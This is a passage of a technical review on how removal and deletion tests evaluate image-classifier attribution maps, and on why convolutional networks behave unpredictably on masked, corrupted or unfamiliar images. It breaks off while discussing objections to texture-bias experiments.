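# Out-of-distribution behaviour of convolutional networks and why perturbed inputs may not reveal a model's reasoning

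## How removal tests work and what they assume

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "pickup truck", and a confidence score for that label. It learns its rules from labelled examples and nobody writes them down, so researchers have to experiment to find out which parts of a picture a label depends on. The usual experiment is a removal test, in which a researcher hides, blurs or scrambles part of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the confidence falls. Researchers take a large fall to mean that the hidden part mattered. But a photograph with a grey patch is unusual input for a program trained on whole photographs, so some of the fall may come from the patch itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

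### Classifiers and the images they learn from

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical one on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The network then sets negative responses to zero, keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood (a step called pooling), and passes the resulting maps to the next layer, which has its own filters. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responds to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs.

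The last layers combine all this into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into confidences by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes, so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. An ordinary softmax classifier therefore cannot answer "none of these", and its confidences add up to 1 even when the input is television static. A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into a grid of patches and processes them as a set, using information from every patch to process each one.

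The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples came. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that this population never or almost never produces. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, expect models to generalise well only when test inputs come from the training distribution. One reason is that a classifier can rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, such as a highway behind a car, and then fail when cars appear without highways. Its confidence may not fall with its accuracy. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a handwritten-digit classifier that made a prediction with 91% confidence on an image of random noise.

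### Attribution maps and faithfulness

An attribution map gives every pixel or region a score for its supposed importance to one prediction. Six methods of computing such maps come up again and again:

- Gradients measure how much the class score would move if a pixel changed very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, adds up the gradients along a straight path to the real image, and multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and its reference value.
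- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient for the class, and sums them into a coarse heatmap.
- LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a feature adds to the score over all the orders in which features could arrive.

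Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including the value that replaces an absent feature, which Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all need. Their smallest example is the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients credits each feature with ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the second feature all the credit when the reference is (1, 0). If the two features are always equal in the real data, (1, 0) never occurs. Several explanation methods therefore depend on a choice of replacement value before any removal test is applied to them.

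Researchers need a way to tell which of the many conflicting maps to believe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They argue that human approval can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could already tell how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test explanations against the model's own behaviour, and removal tests are the most direct way to do this.

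### From a grey square to a deletion curve

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across test images and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, confidence in "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", for a ball also in the picture. They concluded that the network localises objects.

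Soon afterwards researchers began to use removal to grade explanations. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach and colleagues introduced a method that divides the class score among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network. They tested the resulting pixel scores on handwritten digits by flipping pixels in order of score, which can add parts of strokes as well as erase them. In images of a 3, they first flipped the pixels that counted most against the answer 8. When some intermediate fractions of the pixels had been flipped, the network classified the 3 as an 8.

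Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the idea to colour photographs. They replaced 9-by-9 blocks with random colour values, most relevant block first, until they had replaced 100 blocks (15.7% of the image). They then averaged the drop in the class score over all steps and over 5,040 images per dataset. As a control, they also replaced blocks in random order. Gradient maps did better than random order, at least at first, on photographs from the collection that had supplied the classifier's training images, but worse on a different collection of scenes with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues attributed the worse result to the second collection lying outside the classifier's training data, where its gradients mean little.

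The version now in general use comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Their deletion test runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its confidence *p*₀ in the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by the attribution map, highest first.
3. Set the next batch of top-ranked pixels to a fill value, here zero.
4. Run the classifier again and record its confidence *p*₁ in the same class, even if another class now leads.
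5. Repeat until every pixel has gone, after *n* steps, and plot confidence against the fraction removed.

The score is the area under this curve. With straight lines between the points it is

Deletion = (1/*n*) × [(*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2 + (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 + … + (*p*ₙ₋₁ + *p*ₙ)/2]

A small area means that confidence collapsed early, which counts in the map's favour. The insertion test goes the other way: it starts from a heavily blurred copy, restores the top-ranked pixels first, and rewards a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues used both to promote their own method, RISE, which multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the confidence that survives it. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with a convolutional network called ResNet50, they obtained these scores:

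| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The table has no row for a random ranking, so a reader cannot tell how much of each score a random ranking would achieve. RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels towards zero, and the deletion test sets pixels to zero. This similarity could explain some of RISE's lead on the deletion test.

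Sharp maps also tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain why RISE does well on insertion and the rival method introduced in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) does well on deletion. The paper prefers deletion on the grounds that its early steps stay close to the real image, while the version of insertion used there starts from a black one.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

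Researchers who study text classifiers often make a single cut in place of a whole curve. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such models, fixed the two usual measures. Write *m*(*x*) for the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full input *x*, and *r* for the part that the explanation picks out. Then

Comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

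High comprehensiveness is good because removing the evidence should lower the model's confidence. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means the selected part alone supports nearly the original confidence. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the evidence it supposedly relied on.

DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random selections as a baseline for the real ones. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random selections. On long articles about clinical trials, where the model itself was weak, LIME scored 0.006 and random selections scored −0.001, a difference too small to mean much.

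Scoring above chance does not guarantee that an explanation is good, because the measures depend on how the model treats incomplete text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words on the clinical-trial task from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. The random words were no better as explanations, so the procedure had probably changed only the model's output on incomplete text.

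### What a fall in confidence measures

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat" with confidence 0.95. Greying out the fifth of the image that an attribution map ranks highest lowers confidence to 0.30, a drop of 65 percentage points. Greying out a random fifth of the original image instead lowers it to 0.38, a drop of 57 points. Only 8 of the 65 points are therefore evidence that the map's ranking is better than a random one.

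The 57-point drop has two possible causes. Removing a random fifth of the image removes some real evidence, since the scattered holes touch every part of the cat. The holes may also do harm of their own by making the picture unlike anything in the training distribution. The control can't separate these effects. Even the 8-point margin is a fair comparison only if the random holes resemble the chosen ones in size and shape, because a thousand grey specks damage an image differently from one grey rectangle.

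Every score in this family therefore assumes that a fall in confidence measures lost evidence. This assumption can be wrong because softmax confidence in one class also depends on the logits of the others. Suppose that only two classes matter, with logits of 5 for "tabby cat" and 2 for a rival. Confidence in the cat is 0.95. If the fill value raises the rival's logit to 5.85 and leaves the cat's at 5, confidence in the cat drops to 0.30. The curve shows the full 65-point fall, even though the classifier's evidence for a cat has not changed.

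Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests that erase the most relevant parts of an input also assume that the parts contribute independently of one another. If either of two wheels is enough for a network to predict "bicycle", removing one changes nothing, and a test that removes single parts will rate both as unimportant. They note that other researchers have criticised this assumption with good reason. Removing parts in a different order, or in groups, helps with this problem but does not address the problem of the fill.

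Researchers recognised this difficulty early. Samek and colleagues wrote in an appendix that an ideal fill would remove information without adding spurious structure or moving the image far from natural data, and they compared four candidates. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier might mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon, so they began insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they kept a constant fill, because blurring small regions hardly lowered the confidence of a good classifier. But if fills are judged by how fast they lower confidence, a fill that disrupts the classifier in its own right will seem better.

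Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, argued that every way of removing evidence from an image also introduces some. For example, if a region is painted green, the classifier may detect grass, which raises the score of animals that usually stand on grass, such as giraffes. They also produced a mask that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat. To keep their mask-making network from adapting to any one fill, they varied the fill at random, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half. For scoring saliency maps, they preferred cropping the image to masking it.

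Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, ran into the same problem when they searched for the smallest region whose deletion would destroy a prediction. When they optimised a mask to suppress the label of a photograph with a pole in it, the result left the pole intact but added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. On a picture of a cup, it added swirls along the rim. They wanted to explain how a network behaves in normal use, where they argued such images have a negligible probability of appearing. To keep the masks from depending on fine detail, they made them smooth and coarse and shifted them slightly at random. They also found that blur was less likely to produce these artefacts than noise or a constant colour.

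Neither paper measured how much of the fall in score in an ordinary removal test comes from the fill. Fong and Vedaldi's worst masks came from an optimiser that searched for any mask that would lower the score, whereas a deletion curve follows a ranking fixed in advance. Dabkowski and Gal described the giraffe as a possibility and did not report how often this happens.

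## Why convolutional networks fail on images unlike their training data

How much harm a fill value does depends on how the network responds to pictures unlike its training data. Researchers fit the network to training examples, then measure its accuracy on held-out pictures from the same source. Neither step includes photographs with part of the image greyed out, so nobody has checked the label and confidence the network returns for them.

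### Equally accurate networks that disagree elsewhere

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks that score alike on ordinary test images. Such networks may behave differently on other images, and their ordinary test scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

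To measure this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data and settings. Only the random seed differed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger convolutional network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. They then tested all the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs. Mean accuracies were as follows, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

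| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The lower averages could mean that pixelation destroys useful detail. That would not explain the wider spread, because every copy received the same pixelated pictures. The spread is also too large to be due to chance alone, since random errors over 50,000 pictures would make an accuracy near 20% vary by only about 0.2 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on damaged ones.

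Two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different labels for 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Some of this increase is expected, because the networks mislabel most ObjectNet pictures and can give different wrong labels for the same picture.

A medical example in the same paper concerns confidence, which is closer to what removal tests measure. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, on the four types of camera in the training data. Their calibration differed clearly on a fifth type that was absent from training. A deletion curve could likewise depend partly on the random seed of the network under test. The study did not include a deletion test, so its figures don't show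 how large that effect would be.

### Shortcuts

Retraining with another random seed does not always change the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label so well that any network making the best use of that training data would have relied on it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data from the same source as the training set but fails when conditions change, such as recognising a car by the highway behind it. The researchers demonstrated this with a toy dataset of white stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the two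 classes, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. A small fully connected network learned the location rule. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location.

Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position. Convolutional networks can still learn other shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe some that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". A pneumonia classifier worked at the hospitals that had supplied its X-rays but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.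 ImageNet networks also rely heavily on texture. Two perturbation tests in the next section measure this tendency and give conflicting results.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training objective, which only requires a classifier to separate the classes in its dataset, using any features that work. The classifier doesn't have to learn what a complete cow looks like, so it has no basis for treating a picture of a cow with a rectangular hole as impossible.

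Removal tests are useful for finding shortcuts. If covering the grass lowers the score for "cow", the classifier may be relying on the grass. But the fill used to cover a region can also resemble a shortcut cue. Green paint might resemble grass in Dabkowski and Gal's giraffe example, and a bright square on an X-ray might affect the pneumonia classifier in the same way as a hospital's metal token.

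### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the usual architecture does not guarantee that confidence falls as inputs become stranger. Each ReLU unit in a network passes positive values on unchanged and sets negative values to zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so every logit is a linear function of the pixel values. The possible on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

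Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number *a*.
2. A straight line that leaves one of these regions never re-enters it, and there are only finitely many regions. Beyond some value of *a*, the scaled input therefore stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, each class has a logit equal to a slope times *a*, plus a constant.
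4. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows with *a*, and the softmax turns this growing margin into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have logits 2*a* + 1 and *a*, where *a* is the scale of the input. At *a* = 1 the logits are 3 and 1, and the first class gets a confidence of 0.88. Changing only the scale, to *a* = 5, gives logits of 11 and 5 and raises the confidence to 0.998. The theorem fails only where two classes have identical slopes for every pixel, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

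The proof requires input values that can grow without limit, but pixels, including those of a masked image, lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It can't be used to predict a network's confidence on a photograph with a grey patch, and only illustrates how little the architecture constrains confidence away from the training data.

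Their experiments within the valid pixel range are more relevant to removal tests. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average top confidence of 0.949 on real test photographs and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. A network for handwritten digits did better, as its average confidence dropped from 0.991 to 0.463.

In another experiment, they scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then replaced any out-of-range values with the nearest valid ones. On CIFAR-10, the typical scaling factor was 8.1, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of uniformly random colour values past the maximum, so roughly two thirds of the pixels in a typical image would have been pure white. Mostly white images with coloured specks are not very different from those in the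 last stages of a deletion test, although this experiment used small networks and tiny images.

Hein and colleagues also tried training networks to give every class equal confidence on noise images. For CIFAR-10, confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and the error rate on real photographs stayed at 8.87%. The training also reduced confidence on some other kinds of unfamiliar image, but not all. Average confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.327 on pictures of house numbers, which were not part of this training, but barely changed on photographs of objects from other classes, from 0.764 to 0.761.

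### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs moved away from the training data, predictions often drifted towards the same constant prediction, which is the best a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a confidence equal to its share of the training data, or 0.1% each for 1,000 equally common classes.

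The researchers tested networks on eight image and text datasets. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate them, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions got closer, on average, to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a weakening signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the input. Features from training images lie mostly along a small number of directions that the weights amplify. Features from unfamiliar images lie partly along other directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate near the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features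 at a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues' finding is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem because the two concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues consider an input whose values grow without limit, so the slopes eventually outweigh the biases. Kang and colleagues study inputs of ordinary size whose signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The noise result on CIFAR-10 falls between the two. The confidence of 0.825 is lower than on real photographs but far above the 0.1 of a constant guess, so a network can drift towards that guess and still be very confident.

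Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, images that an algorithm had altered to mislead a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant guess and produced larger internal features than normal. The second was a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the face moved predictions towards the constant guess, as expected, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the estimated age. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases the unfamiliar content seems to have lined up with directions that the weights amplify.

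Either outcome is a problem for a removal test. If the prediction for a masked image drifts towards the constant guess, confidence in the original class falls whichever pixels the researcher removed. If the fill resembles something the network has learned, the prediction moves in a definite direction instead. The difference between blur and speckle suggests that the choice of fill can determine which happens, but Kang and colleagues did not test masked images.

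### Edges, normalisation and small shifts

Some weaknesses come from the way convolutional networks process an image. A filter that detects vertical edges responds equally to the side of a grey patch and a door frame of the same contrast. Max pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so a sharp artificial edge can displace a fainter real one beside it. A patch can therefore add features and suppress others outside its borders.

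*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a collection of distorted photographs, provides an indirect test of whether artificial edges harm recognition. One of its distortions divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid and alternately brightens and darkens the cells, which leaves the objects in place but adds hard borders all over them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the right one of 16 broad categories for 23.4% of these pictures, compared with 6.25% for guessing and 63.4% for the best human participant. However, the same ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% over all six distortions, so the result doesn't show that artificial edges are especially harmful. The changes in brightness may also have caused some of the errors.

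Batch normalisation causes a different problem when image statistics change. Many convolutional networks use it to keep each filter's responses on a standard scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, the network estimates both from the current batch of images, but afterwards it normally uses stored values from the training data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats the mismatch between these stored values and the statistics of damaged images as a cause of errors.

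A hypothetical filter shows how large the effect could be. Suppose its responses to training images follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. After normalisation, the half above 2 are positive and pass through the next ReLU, ignoring the learned rescaling that usually comes in between. If masked images lower the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5, only about 2% of responses are still above 2, so the filter's output after the ReLU is zero almost everywhere, even in parts of the image that the mask did not cover.

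The proposed remedy is to re-estimate the mean and standard deviation from unlabelled images of the new kind, without retraining the network. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) includes a damaged picture that the network classifies correctly after this adjustment. This is evidence that the picture still held enough information and that the stored statistics contributed to the error. Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, though, because Kang and colleagues saw similar signal loss in networks with batch normalisation, with a different kind of normalisation, and with none.

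Shifting an image slightly can also change a network's prediction. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps at some layers, often by keeping only every second value. If a row of a map is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second value from the first gives 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same step gives 1, 1, 1. Engineers call this aliasing. The sampling theorem, a classical result in signal processing, specifies how close together samples must be to capture detail of a given fineness. Azulay and Weiss (2018) argue in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that common architectures don't meet this requirement, so small shifts or changes of scale can drastically alter a prediction.

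Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies of each picture teaches networks to tolerate shifts only for pictures very similar to typical training images. A masked photograph is not very similar to them, and aliasing distorts fine detail such as the mask's sharp borders. Moving a mask by even one pixel may therefore affect the score.

### From fooling images to corruption benchmarks

Researchers knew about several of these failures before they could explain them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that no person could recognise but that convolutional networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. One looked like white static, and the network labelled it a lion. They found these images with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter pictures and keep the ones that score best, or by following the gradient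 of the class score. The results don't show how often a network would respond this way to a strange picture that nobody had optimised for a high score.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested networks on ordinary image damage rather than worst cases. They introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 75 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet photographs, counting each level of severity separately. The pixelated and blurred pictures on which the 50 copies of ResNet-50 diverged came from this dataset. They found almost no change in relative robustness, which measures the additional errors that corruption causes, between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets that followed.

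ImageNet-C became the standard test despite some objections. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that the test underestimates robustness in many applications because it gives models no chance to adapt to the damage in the pictures. A camera with a dirty lens, for example, keeps producing the same damage, so a system could adapt to it. Removal tests usually don't allow adaptation either, so ImageNet-C resembles them closely in this respect.

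### How far newer networks have closed the gap

By 2025, ImageNet-C was no longer a hard test for the best networks. Li and colleagues argue that its distortions were no longer unfamiliar either. Many current networks learn from LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which already includes many blurred, noisy and compressed images. Li and colleagues therefore designed the distortions in LAION-C to be too artificial to appear in LAION. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40.

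The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. In the accuracies below, "Checkerboard" is the grid of bright and dark cells, "Shapes" covers the picture with squares, circles and stars, and "Stickers" covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

| Model or person | All six distortions | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional, ImageNet only) | 19.9% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
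| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional, LAION) | 42.3% | 54.2% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| ViT-B (transformer, LAION) | 36.4% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional, LAION) | 54.8% | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-H (transformer, LAION) | 57.3% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| EVA-G (transformer, large-scale pretraining) | 67.5% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| Best human participant | 55.2% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |

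Convolution by itself does not explain ResNet-50's weak result, since ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional and scored more than twice as high. ConvNeXt-B also beat the LAION-trained transformer of the same size class, although that transformer divides images into fairly coarse patches. Among the largest models, the transformers lead, but they differ from ConvNeXt-XXL in both training and architecture, so the table can't separate the effects of these differences. Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o, which scored 54.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%. Newer versions have since replaced both.

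To check whether low scores only meant that the distortions had destroyed the pictures, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on distorted images of the same kinds. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures redrawn as short coloured line segments, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other photographs. Accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed above 99%. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, and much of the original failure came from unfamiliarity. However, Li and colleagues think the retrained network probably relies on cues that the original never used.

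The Shapes and Stickers distortions are the closest to a removal test because they cover parts of the image. They hide more than 60% of the object at the mildest level and more than 90% at the strongest. ResNet-50 was barely better than guessing on Stickers, while EVA-G was right more than half the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use whatever background remains visible. The errors of models and people overlapped only modestly, which also suggests that they rely on different cues. If so, a modern network may remain confident when a mask covers the object because the background alone is enough. This would not mean that the network makes no use of the object in an intact photograph.

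### Where the gains come from

Training on altered copies of the training images, known as augmentation, helps mostly with corruptions of the same kind. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting Batch Normalization* found that training with added noise makes a network better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and altered contrast. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also cites evidence that training on specific corruptions does not carry over to new ones. Li and colleagues cite a finding that some augmentations raised ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled the corruptions in the test.

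Training on web-scale data could work in the same way, because images from the internet already include the kinds of variation that augmentation adds. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) tested this on CLIP, a type of network that learns to match pictures with captions, using ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes. CLIP recognised 35% of the drawings that had no close match in its training set, LAION, and up to 69% of those with near duplicates there, so similarity to the training images matters.

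Mayilvahanan and colleagues then deleted the 8.3 million training pictures that were closer to a test drawing than any ImageNet training photograph was, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the drawings dropped from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches therefore account for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. The researchers think the rest comes from other properties of the training data, such as its scale and diversity.

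Deleting them still left many other drawings in the training data. A network that has learned from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs may need little more to recognise a drawing of a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter experiment, in which CLIP was trained on about 57 million natural photographs and no drawings or other artistic renditions. It did significantly worse on renditions than a CLIP model trained on the same number of ordinary web pictures, and the gap persisted at every scale tested. Together, the two experiments suggest that a network can do without near copies of the test images but benefits greatly from some exposure to the same general kind of image. Photographs masked with flat grey patches are probably rare on the web, so high scores on drawings or blurred pictures are weak evidence about how a network handles masked photographs.

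Training also affects how well convolutional networks handle unfamiliar images. *DINOv3* (2025) trained ConvNeXt networks to imitate a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. At every size, they clearly outperformed ConvNeXts trained on labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet, both on ObjectNet and on a set of artistic renditions. This shows that convolutional networks can become much more robust without a change of architecture, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data used to train the large model.

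Researchers have not agreed on a general explanation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists theories based on texture, coarse versus fine detail, and the shape of the boundaries between classes. It notes that large evaluations contradict several assumptions about texture and similar biases. Newer models also show something like the drift that Kang and colleagues described. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which CLIP's internal representations of different pictures became more alike as damage to the pictures increased.

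Even a robust pretrained network can lose that robustness when adapted to a new task. *MoPET* (2026) reports that several large pretrained networks lost a median of roughly 8 percentage points of accuracy on damaged medical images. DINOv3 lost 4.5 points when the researchers retrained the entire network on the medical task and 29.9 points when they used the AdaptFormer method instead.

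## Texture or shape: two perturbation tests that disagree

A classifier could recognise a cat in a photograph by its outline or its fur. To find out whether convolutional networks rely on shape or texture, researchers have altered photographs to remove one cue or make the two conflict. Two such tests led to opposite conclusions about ResNet-50. It mostly followed texture in one test, but in the other, smoothing away fine texture reduced its accuracy far less than scrambling small-scale shape did. Both tests used altered images, and their strangeness could have influenced the results.

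### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks recognised these much less well than people did. But networks also cope badly with any sudden change from photographs to sketches, so this result could not establish whether they rely on texture. The researchers wanted images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, but whose statistics stay closer to those of photographs.

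They made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which uses a trained convolutional network to combine two pictures. An algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until its feature maps roughly resemble those of one picture, say a cat, and the correlations between its filter responses, averaged over all positions, roughly match those of another, say a close-up of elephant skin. Matching the feature maps preserves the cat's layout. Averaging discards position, so matching the correlations copies the skin's surface pattern but not its layout. ResNet-50 labelled the resulting image, a cat with wrinkled grey skin, an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

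Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. Ten people saw the images briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

Shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

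People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, scored 42.9%, 31.2% and 17.2%.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training data, not the network's design.

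### Objections to the conflicting images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made three objections to this experiment. One is that the transferred textures also carry colour and small shapes. In an image that combines a boat with a texture of chairs, for example, parts of chairs remain visible. Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this in their definition of texture, which counts a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. A network that outputs "bottle" may therefore have recognised the outline of a small bottle.

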